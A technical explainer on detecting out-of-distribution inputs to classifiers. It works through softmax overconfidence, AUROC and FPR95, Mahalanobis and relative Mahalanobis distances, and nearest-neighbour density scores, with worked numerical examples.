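# Density-based and nearest-neighbour estimates of how typical an input is under a training distribution

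## What is being estimated, and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input does not resemble the data a machine-learning model was trained on. For example, a classifier whose only outputs are "cat" and "dog" will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and explains that the network has learned features that separate cats from dogs. If the aeroplane happens to contain one of these features, that feature determines the label, however little the picture looks like either animal.

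The network computes its confidence from a raw score for each class. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose pointed shapes raise the cat score, and the aeroplane, with its wings and tail, scores 6 for cat and 1 for dog. The probability of "cat" is then e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3%. The two probabilities have to add up to 100%, with no share for "neither", and the 99.3% reflects only how far the cat score exceeds the dog score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

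A classifier can become more confident as inputs move further from its training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gap between the top score and the others grows without limit, and the softmax probability of the top class tends to 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. The paper also reports results on real images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard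 set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers.

Confidence is some help in detecting unusual inputs. In the digit experiment, a random digit received higher confidence than a random patch of noise about 90% of the time. But confidence works poorly on harder tasks. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and set each confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet images passed. On average, more than 60% of images from outside ImageNet also passed. The alternative is to ignore the output probabilities and check whether the new input lies where the training data lie.

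### Embeddings, density and covariance

An embedding, or feature vector, is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at a chosen layer, usually the last one before the output. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, divide the classifier into an encoder, which turns the input x into a vector h with D coordinates, and a final linear step, which computes the class scores as Wh + b. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used a CIFAR-10 network with D = 512. Each input to that network becomes a point in 512-dimensional space, and the training set becomes a cloud of points. One can then ask whether the aeroplane's point falls inside the cloud.

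Raw pixels are a poor space for estimating how typical an image is, because moving a cat three pixels to the left changes most of the pixel values without changing the cat. Words have a similar problem, since two sentences can mean the same thing and share hardly any words. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input can be close to the others in pixel space but far from them in a learned representation. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found that advanced models of pixel density trained on CIFAR-10 could rate images of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10's own images. Training a classifier tends to pull embeddings of the same class together and push different classes apart, so distances between embeddings have at least some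 relation to meaning. But the embedding keeps what helped with the training task, so one trained to tell cats from dogs may lack the features that distinguish an aeroplane.

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. It is high where samples from the training distribution are tightly packed and low where they are sparse. A point's density depends on the coordinates used, and the ranking of points by density can too. For example, if a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout, so no value is rarer than another. If the same data is recorded as x², the density becomes 5 at the point that used to be 0.1 and about 0.56 at the point that used to be 0.9. Each layer of a network similarly represents inputs in its own coordinates, so "low density" always means low density at a particular layer.

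The mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ describe the cloud's position and shape. μ is the average of the training embeddings, and Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over them. The diagonal entries of Σ give the variance of each coordinate, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The off-diagonal entries matter because a combination of values can be unusual even when each value is common. For example, a height of 190 cm and a weight of 50 kg are each unremarkable, but few people have both. One standard estimate fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud to each class, using the class mean and a covariance matrix. The other measures the distance to the nearest training embeddings and makes no assumption about the cloud's shape.

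### In and out of distribution, near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, use a stricter definition, in which a distribution is OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars are OOD in this sense for a dataset of animals. Li and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves as an example of ID and OOD data, which does not fit the stricter definition. This report uses the looser definition, which allows overlap, so some OOD inputs may be indistinguishable, one at a time, from ID inputs.

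The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates semantic shift, in which new classes appear, from covariate shift, in which the inputs change in style or quality. The aeroplane is an example of semantic shift, while a cartoon of a cat is an example of covariate shift because the style has changed but the correct label is still "cat".

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD inputs resemble it much less. When the training set is CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as the bottles and apples in CIFAR-100, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs can be much harder to detect. In *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), a detector built on the image-and-text model CLIP separated handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 perfectly, but it ranked about 92% of pairs of CIFAR-10 and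 CIFAR-100 images correctly.

The labels "near-OOD" and "far-OOD" are not used consistently. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), used "near" for data that differs from the training set only in meaning, and "far" for data that also differs visibly in style. ImageNet's 1,000 categories are too varied to group by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how badly detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. They put iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, in the far group, but *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists it as near. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), depict the difference as distance in feature space. This illustrates the idea well but is a poor basis for testing distance scores, because they would succeed on far-OOD data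 by definition.

### Rare, foreign or wrong

Three questions about an input often run together. Is it rare? Does it come from another distribution? Will the model get it wrong?

A hairless cat may be rare in a training set full of tabbies but is still in-distribution (ID). A photograph of a tabby from a different website comes from another distribution, yet its embedding may fall in the middle of the training embeddings. A picture of a cat and a dog side by side can be both common and ID, and the classifier may still give the "wrong" label. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated predicting errors and detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as separate problems. The two coincide for the aeroplane, because no correct label is available. They differ for a blurry photograph of a dog, which Zhang and colleagues count as ID because "dog" is a known label, even though the blur may move its embedding a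 long way.

The best score can depend on the question. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on a network's output probabilities were best at catching its mistakes on in-distribution data. Under strong shifts, scores based on the geometry of the embeddings did better on convolutional networks, the older of the two image architectures they compared.

A large distance is most directly evidence that an input is rare. Concluding that the input comes from another distribution requires a further premise, that OOD inputs land at such distances more often than ID inputs do. Li and colleagues deny that one can rely on this premise in general.

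### From a score to a detector

Choosing a threshold turns any score into a detector. Here, a higher score means a more anomalous input. The usual procedure is to score a set of ID inputs held out from training, find the value below which 95% of them fall, and flag everything above it. The inputs must be held out because the estimate fits its own training points too well; for instance, the nearest training embedding to a training input is that input's own embedding. Sun and colleagues stress that setting the threshold requires no OOD data, which helps because nobody can collect unknown inputs in advance. OOD data are used afterwards to measure the detector's errors.

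Take ten ID and ten OOD inputs with these scores:

| Inputs | Scores, lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| ID | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 15 |
| OOD | 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 17, 18, 19, 20 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a threshold. The ten OOD and ten ID inputs here form 100 pairs. The OOD input with score 9 ranks above eight ID inputs, the four with scores from 11 to 14 rank above nine each, and the other five rank above all ten. That makes 8 + 36 + 50 = 94 pairs, so the AUROC is 94%, compared with 50% for guessing.

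FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. In the example, 95% of ten ID inputs is 9.5, so the threshold has to accept all ten and sits at 15. Five of the ten OOD inputs score below that, so FPR95 is 50%. Most of this error comes from one outlying ID input, since a threshold of 10 would have accepted the other nine and only one OOD input. A single outlier like this barely changes AUROC, so a score can have an excellent AUROC and a mediocre FPR95.

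Papers define FPR95 in two ways. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treat ID inputs as the positive class, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. Under this convention, the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, catching all ten OOD inputs means flagging everything from 9 upwards, including two ID inputs, so FPR95 is 20% instead of 50%. AUROC is 94% under both conventions. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in use and some papers that state neither. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification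 of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers using one convention cite papers using the other without mentioning the difference. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

Results can also depend heavily on the choice of OOD set, which a single figure does not show. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a score based on adjusted output probabilities, with one threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. At that threshold, ODIN also accepted 4.3% of images from Tiny ImageNet (a set of everyday objects), 11.4% from a set of scenes, and 50.9% from a set of house numbers. Tiny ImageNet is usually labelled near OOD and the house numbers far OOD. Far sets are supposed to be easier to detect, but ODIN did much worse on the house numbers.

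The test sets are also flawed, because some of their images are in-distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD sets commonly used with ImageNet. Among the images whose status was clear, 59.5% in Places and 57.0% in Species showed an object from an ImageNet category. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, it counts as an error. Removing these images cut the measured FPR95 by more than half in some cases.

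Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but anyone acting on a flag needs to take this into account. Suppose 100 inputs in 10,000 are OOD and the detector catches every one. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it also flags 495 of the other 9,900, so about one flag in six is correct. When OOD inputs are rare, a large distance can therefore be weak evidence that an input is OOD, even if the detector is nearly perfect.

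Five kinds of evidence help determine when a large distance can be trusted. Statistical theory can show how an estimate behaves if its assumptions hold, and how much data it needs. Measurements of embeddings can show whether real networks roughly satisfy those assumptions. Benchmark comparisons can show which score does better on given networks and datasets, though seldom why. Oracle experiments, which give a detector information it would not have in real use, such as labelled OOD examples, can show how much error comes from the embedding and how much from the score. Applied tests, in medicine for example, can show whether a score detects the shifts that occur in practice.

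## The Gaussian estimate: class means, a shared covariance and the Mahalanobis distance

The standard parametric estimate models the training embeddings of each class as a Gaussian. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* for classifiers that are already trained, and it leaves the network unchanged. The method runs the labelled training set through the network, records the embeddings, and computes the mean of each class and the spread around those means in each direction. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class mean, scaled by that spread.

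### From class densities to a distance

Write h_i for the embedding of training input i, N_c for the number of training inputs in class c, and N for the total number. The method needs a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them:

μ_c = (1/N_c) × the sum of h_i over the inputs in class c

Σ = (1/N) × the sum of (h_i − μ_c)(h_i − μ_c)ᵀ over all inputs, where c is the class of input i

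The second formula uses each embedding's deviation from its own class mean, so the difference between the cat and dog means does not add to the covariance. A covariance matrix that all classes share is called tied. Sharing allows the examples from every class to be used to estimate one matrix. With 512 coordinates, that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and a single class rarely has enough examples to estimate them well.

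The logarithm of the density of class c at a new embedding h is then

log p(h | c) = −½ [D log 2π + log det Σ + (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

The first term in the brackets depends only on the number of coordinates D, and the second only on the volume of the cloud. Both are the same for every class and every input, so they cannot affect a ranking. The third term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from h to the class mean. The class with the highest density at h is therefore the one at the smallest squared distance, and the score is

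M(h) = the minimum over all classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front, which makes it a measure of confidence.

This shortcut works only if the classes share a covariance. Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*, point out that if each class has its own covariance, log det Σ differs between classes and can't be dropped. Without it, a class whose points are very spread out would seem close to everything.

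The score also leaves out how common each class is, which matters for choosing a label, and the lecture notes of Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) include a term for it. The score uses only the nearest class, whereas the density of the whole training distribution sums over all classes. This makes little difference, because with K equally common classes the log-density of the nearest class and that of the whole distribution differ by at most log K, or 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

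Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and there are two classes, with means (0, 0) and (6, 0). The tied covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so within each class the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 0.5. The point (3, 0) is halfway between the means, and its squared Mahalanobis distance to either is 3²/4 = 2.25. The point (0, 2) is closest to the first mean, at a squared distance of 2²/0.25 = 16. So (0, 2) is farther from its nearest mean than (3, 0) is in Mahalanobis distance, even though it is closer in Euclidean distance, at 2 units rather than 3.

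The Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs correctly if the Gaussian model is correct. Under that model, in two dimensions, about a third of the samples from a class have a squared distance from the class mean greater than 2.25, but only about one in 3,000 has a squared distance greater than 16.

### Why Gaussians with one covariance?

Lee and colleagues justified the model by its connection to softmax. Let π_c be the share of class c in the data. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class c given h is π_c p(h | c), divided by the sum of the same product over all classes. The part of log p(h | c) that contains h expands to

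−½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c

The first of these terms is the same for every class, so the factor it contributes cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The remaining terms form a linear function of h for each class, with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and constant −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. Applying softmax to these functions gives the class probabilities, so Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier.

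In the example, the score of the second class exceeds that of the first by 1.5 times the first coordinate, minus 4.5. At (3, 0) the scores are equal, so each class has a probability of 50%. The first class has a probability of 98.9% at both (0, 2) and (0, 200), because the second coordinate appeared only in the term that cancelled. The Mahalanobis distance keeps that term, so it can flag an input that the classifier labels with confidence.

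A softmax classifier does not, conversely, imply Gaussian embeddings. Softmax gives the probability of each class at a given h, and this can be exactly right however the embeddings are distributed. Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* makes this point about logistic regression, which is softmax with two classes. (LDA, or linear discriminant analysis, is the statistician's name for the tied Gaussian model.) Stanford's machine-learning lecture notes give a counterexample using Poisson distributions, which describe counts. If the average count is 2 in one class and 6 in the other, the log-odds between them at a count of x are x log 3 − 4. This is linear in x, so the classifier is correct, even though the counts are whole numbers and their variance is three times as large in one class as in the other.

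Lee and colleagues also supported the Gaussian assumption with an experiment, in which they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. This is weak evidence that the classes are Gaussian, because a badly wrong density can still put the boundary between two classes in roughly the right place. In a simulation by Penn State, each class has a density with one narrow hump and one wide one. The shared-covariance Gaussian model mislabelled 23.2% of the test points, and logistic regression mislabelled 22.1%. Yet the Gaussian fitted to the first class peaks at about −1.2, where the true density is less than half its value at −2. A detector that relied on this fit would rate a point at −1.2 as more typical than one at −2.

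There are also specific reasons to doubt that every class has the same covariance. Ahuja and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and plotted its two final outputs, where the two classes formed clusters with clearly different shapes. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, attribute the problem to softmax. The class scores are inner products, so labels depend largely on the direction of an embedding, and training tends to spread each class along its own ray from the origin. Classes that stretch in different directions cannot share a covariance matrix. The Mahalanobis distance may still work as a score, but its link to softmax does not guarantee that.

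### Which directions count most

The example was easy because its covariance matrix was diagonal. Rotating the axes gives any covariance matrix this form. The new axes are the eigenvectors u_1, …, u_D of Σ, and each eigenvalue λ_j is the variance within classes along u_j. In these coordinates the squared distance is a plain sum:

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = y_1²/λ_1 + y_2²/λ_2 + … + y_D²/λ_D, where y_j = u_jᵀ(h − μ_c)

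Each term is the squared distance of h from the mean in one direction, measured in standard deviations. A deviation of a given length therefore adds most to the sum in the direction where the training data vary least. In the example, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 along the first axis and 4 along the second. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024), which credits the distance to a 1936 paper by Mahalanobis, uses this property to monitor machinery. Readings that normally stay nearly constant, or keep a nearly constant relation to each other, trigger an alarm when they drift slightly.

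Whether the same weighting suits a neural network depends on the directions in which OOD inputs deviate. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with a CIFAR-10 network that had 512-dimensional embeddings, using photographs of house numbers as OOD data. The nine directions with the highest variance gave an AUROC of 88.1%, while the other 503 gave 94.1%, slightly more than the 93.9% of the full sum. But the low-variance directions helped little in telling the ten classes apart. A linear classifier that used only those was right on 20.5% of images, while one that used the top nine was right on 94.1%, as many as with all 512. (For the classifiers, they computed the directions without first subtracting the class means.) So the score relied mainly on information that contributed little to classification. *MaRS* (2026) describes a similar pattern in residual vectors from microscope images. Relative to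 normal variation, the deviations of OOD images were on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones.

Other networks behave differently. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed the score for several modern image models using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. One model did best with mostly low-variance directions. Some nearly matched their best result with a few high-variance directions, and others needed most of the directions.

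Dividing by small eigenvalues also makes the score very sensitive to errors in estimating them. A common remedy is to add a small constant r to every eigenvalue, which, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out, caps the weight of any direction at 1/r. With r = 0.25 in the example, the squared distance of (0, 2) falls from 16 to 8, while that of (3, 0) hardly changes. The paper also describes a failure that no reweighting can fix, in which a network maps both ID and OOD inputs into the same few directions and leaves almost nothing in the others for a distance to amplify.

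### The relative distance

The Mahalanobis distance often does poorly on near-OOD inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance from it. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the labels, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

R(h) = M(h) − (h − μ_0)ᵀ Σ_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0)

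This compares how well two models explain the input, one of its nearest class and one of the data in general. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the exact relation to the two densities. With the sign used here, it is

R(h) = −2 log [p(h | nearest class) / p_0(h)] + log (det Σ_0 / det Σ)

where p_0 is the density of the Gaussian fitted to all the data. The last term is the same for every input, so it affects the threshold and not the ranking. It does mean that a score of zero has no special significance.

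Ren and colleagues based the correction on a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. In the 120 directions with the highest variance, CIFAR-10 images were further from the class means on average than CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, the two sets had similar distances. Those directions still contributed a large part of every image's total distance, and their random variation made the difference between the sets harder to detect.

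They showed how severe this can be by simulating data with 1,024 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The two ID classes were centred at −1 and 1 in the first coordinate, and the OOD data at −3 and 3. The other 1,023 coordinates had the same distribution for all inputs. An OOD input is 2 units, or eight standard deviations, further out in the first coordinate, which adds about 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. The other coordinates add about 1,023, with a standard deviation of about 45 across inputs, so the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 83.1%. The class Gaussian and the overall Gaussian are nearly identical in those 1,023 coordinates, so subtracting one distance from the other removes the noise, and the resulting relative distance separated the ID and OOD data perfectly.

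On real near-OOD tasks, the gains ranged from large to slightly negative. The table gives some of the AUROCs Ren and colleagues reported. The DNA task is to recognise sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, and the assistant task is to recognise requests that a virtual assistant was not built to handle. ViT is an image model and BERT is a language model.

| Network | Task | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
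| Convolutional, from scratch | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Convolutional, from scratch | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Convolutional, from scratch | DNA | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| BERT, pretrained only | Assistant requests | 75.5% | 92.0% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Assistant requests | 97.9% | 97.6% |
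| BERT, fine-tuned | DNA | 55.9% | 72.0% |

The correction helped most when the network had been trained on broad data but not yet fine-tuned on the ID classes. Such a network computes many features unrelated to those classes. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of these features, so the correction helps less. Janiak and colleagues later found the same pattern on ImageNet, where the largest gains came from models without fine-tuning. Across twelve fine-tuned models, both scores had an average FPR95 of 37.2%.

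The DNA task is an exception, because the gap stayed wide after fine-tuning. As the convolutional network trained from step 50,000 to step 500,000 on this task, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

### What the correction discards

The two-class example shows the drawback of the correction. With equally common classes, the overall mean is (3, 0). The overall covariance is the tied covariance plus the spread of the class means. The class means lie 3 units either side of the overall mean, which adds 9 to the variance of the first coordinate and nothing to the second, so Σ_0 = diag(13, 0.25). For (3, 0), the second distance is zero and the relative score stays at 2.25. For (0, 2), the second distance is 9/13 + 16, or about 16.69, so the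 score falls from 16 to about −0.69.

| Point | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Top softmax probability | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 98.9% | −0.69 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 50% | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 98.9% | −0.69 |

The ranking has reversed. The point four standard deviations from its class now gets the same score as the class mean, and so would (0, 200). In directions where the class means do not differ, the two Gaussians match, so their distances cancel, even for real anomalies. In this example the relative distance therefore ignores the second coordinate, as softmax does. It still differs from softmax along the first axis, where a distant point such as (20, 0) gets a high relative score even though softmax assigns its label a probability close to 1.

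The correction therefore assumes that OOD inputs deviate in the directions that separate the classes. Ren and colleagues designed their simulation to satisfy this assumption. One can check it on real data by using the subtracted distance alone as a score. Kamoi and Kobayashi did this for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and got an AUROC of 93.9%, the same as with the class means, so subtracting the distance there removes a good detector. Ren and colleagues did it for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and got 52.9%, barely better than guessing, so subtracting it there removes mostly noise.

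The relative distance can still match or outperform the plain Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD data. Linderman and colleagues compared the two scores on the OpenOOD benchmark. For a CIFAR-100 network, using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 58.9% to 80.2% on near-OOD sets and from 69.3% to 83.0% on far-OOD sets. For an ImageNet network, the two scores' far-OOD results were within 0.1 points of each other. The cancellation in the example is complete because the second coordinate has the same mean and variance in both Gaussians. Real anomalies usually deviate in many directions at once, and some of that deviation remains after the subtraction.

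Linderman and colleagues also interpret the relative distance using a model in which a new input either belongs to a known class or starts a new one, whose mean comes from the same broad Gaussian as the known means. If each class is well sampled and compact compared with the data as a whole, the relative distance closely tracks the log-odds between the two. Strictly, the classes cannot be compact in every direction when there are fewer classes than coordinates, because the class means do not differ in some directions. The two scores still gave almost identical AUROCs in their CIFAR tests. Under this interpretation, a high relative distance is evidence of a new class of familiar-looking data, such as an unfamiliar animal among photographs of animals. A corrupted image may fit a new class as badly as it fits the old ones, in which case the comparison is of little use.

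### Extra layers and perturbed inputs

At the end of every block of the network, Lee and colleagues averaged each feature over the image and fitted class means and a shared covariance. They then combined the scores from all the blocks in a weighted sum. Scores from earlier layers often separated OOD images better than those from the last layer, perhaps because early layers retain more detail about the input.

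They also changed each image slightly before scoring it. Using the gradient of the distance with respect to the pixels, they moved every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that brings the embedding closer to its nearest class mean:

x′ = x − ε sign(∇ₓ M)

This lowers the distance for any input, but is meant to lower it more for ID inputs, which would widen the gap. In a test on CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the two additions together raised the AUROC from 93.9% to 99.1%.

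Both additions need data for tuning. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the layer weights using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images, and they took the OOD images from the same dataset used to test the detector. Their results therefore show how well the features can separate ID from OOD images when the kind of anomaly is known. As an alternative, they tuned on adversarial images, which are ID images altered slightly to make the classifier fail. This requires no OOD data, but it assumes that settings that detect deliberate distortions also work for natural ones. The Gaussian model is also harder to justify in earlier layers, because its link to softmax applies only to the layer that feeds into the softmax. Ahuja and colleagues found that giving each class its own covariance helped more in layers further from the output.

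Later work mostly drops both additions. Ren and colleagues described the last layer before the output as the most common choice, and Janiak and colleagues compute their scores from a single embedding per image. Some recent variants change the covariance instead. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) fits a separate covariance for each class, but only within a small subspace where that class's activations concentrate, and discards the rest of the embedding.

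In a typical recent application, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) scores brain recordings by the Mahalanobis distance from their last-layer embeddings to the nearest class mean, using a shared covariance. The distance detected recordings with shuffled channels or an altered sampling rate better than scores based on the network's output did. On recordings with the low frequencies filtered out, its AUROC was consistently below 50%, meaning that these recordings tended to lie closer to the class means than the intact ones.

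## The nearest-neighbour estimate: distance to the k-th closest training example

The nearest-neighbour estimate stores the training embeddings and measures the distance from a new embedding to the k-th closest of them, where k is a whole number fixed in advance. This distance, called the kNN distance, doesn't assume that a class has any particular shape. A Gaussian can badly misrepresent a class that is not shaped like an ellipsoid. If the embeddings of a class form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle, yet the Mahalanobis distance is smallest there, which makes the mean count as the most typical point.

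### From a count to a density

Take n training embeddings in d dimensions and a new embedding h. Draw a ball around h and let it grow until it reaches the k-th closest training embedding, at radius r_k. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the probability of landing there is the density times the ball's volume. The share of training embeddings in the ball, k/n, estimates the same probability. Setting the two equal gives

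p̂(h) = k / (n × V(r_k)), where V(r) = c_d r^d

The constant c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is 2 in one dimension and π in two.

Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry introduced this estimator in *A Nonparametric Estimate of a Multivariate Density Function* (1965). Earlier estimators mostly fixed the size of the neighbourhood and counted the points inside it, whereas theirs fixes the number of points and lets the data determine the size. This helps with unusual inputs, because the distance to the k-th neighbour still distinguishes one remote point from another. A fixed-size ball around a remote point is usually empty, which gives a density estimate of zero however remote the point is.

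Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry used k/(n + 1) instead of k/n. The n training points, sorted by distance from h, divide the space into n + 1 parts: a ball that reaches the first point, a shell between each point and the next, and everything beyond the last. On average, each part holds 1/(n + 1) of the probability, whatever the density and the number of dimensions, so the ball that reaches the k-th point holds k/(n + 1). With thousands of training points, the difference between k/(n + 1) and k/n is negligible.

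A detector needs only the distance. For any density threshold t,

p̂(h) < t exactly when r_k > (k / (n c_d t))^(1/d)

The right-hand side does not depend on h, so flagging every input with an estimated density below t is the same as flagging every input with a kNN distance above some fixed value. One can set that value directly without computing c_d, which in 512 dimensions is about 10⁻³⁸⁰, too small for standard floating-point numbers.

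### The detector

Sun and colleagues turned this into a detector for trained classifiers:

1. Run the training inputs through the network, divide each embedding by its length, and store the results in a bank.
2. Compute the embedding of the new input and divide it by its length too.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every embedding in the bank, and take the k-th smallest.
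4. Flag the input if this distance exceeds a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of ID inputs.

The procedure uses no class labels and no covariance matrix.

Dividing each embedding by its length, which turned out to be essential on the networks tested, puts every embedding on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two embeddings is then 2 sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between them. A point on a sphere in D-dimensional space can move in only D − 1 directions, so the exponent in the density formula is D − 1.

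With two coordinates, the sphere is a circle. Suppose the bank holds five embeddings, at 0°, 5°, 10°, 90° and 95°, and k = 2. A test point at 3° is 2° from its nearest neighbour, at 5°, and 3° from its second nearest, at 0°. Its kNN distance is 2 sin(1.5°), or 0.052. A test point at 50° is 40° away from both of its nearest neighbours, at 10° and 90°, so its kNN distance is 2 sin(20°), or 0.68.

These distances can be converted to densities by replacing the ball with the arc that extends equally far on both sides of the test point. For the point at 3°, the arc is 6° long, or 0.1047 radians, and the estimated density is 2/(5 × 0.1047) = 3.82 per radian. For the point at 50°, the arc is 80° long, or 1.396 radians, and the estimated density is 2/(5 × 1.396) = 0.29 per radian. A distance threshold of 0.2, which corresponds to a density of about 1, accepts the first point and flags the second.

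The density of 0.29 is still too high to take literally. Data spread evenly around the circle would have a density of 0.16, so the estimate makes the middle of an empty 80° gap look denser than average. The arc had to reach the edges of both clusters to include two points, and the formula treats those points as if they were spread evenly over the whole arc. The ranking is right, but the kNN estimate can greatly overstate the density in a gap.

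### Choosing k

A small k makes the estimate noisy. Suppose a corrupted training image adds a sixth embedding to the bank, at 52°. With k = 1, the test point at 50° is now 2° from a neighbour and gets the same score as the point at 3°. With k = 2, its score is unchanged, because its second neighbour is still 40° away.

A large k blurs the estimate because the ball extends into regions with a different density. The table shows the kNN distances with the original five embeddings and adds a test point at 92°, between the two training points of the smaller cluster.

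| Test point | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.12 |
| 92° | 0.035 | 0.052 | 1.31 |
| 50° | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With k = 3, the point at 92° becomes the most anomalous of the three. The small cluster has only two members, so the third neighbour is the distant point at 10°. Similarly, if any class has fewer than k examples in the bank, even its most typical members may get large distances. In that case a large distance means that the class is rare in the training data, and the input may still be in-distribution.

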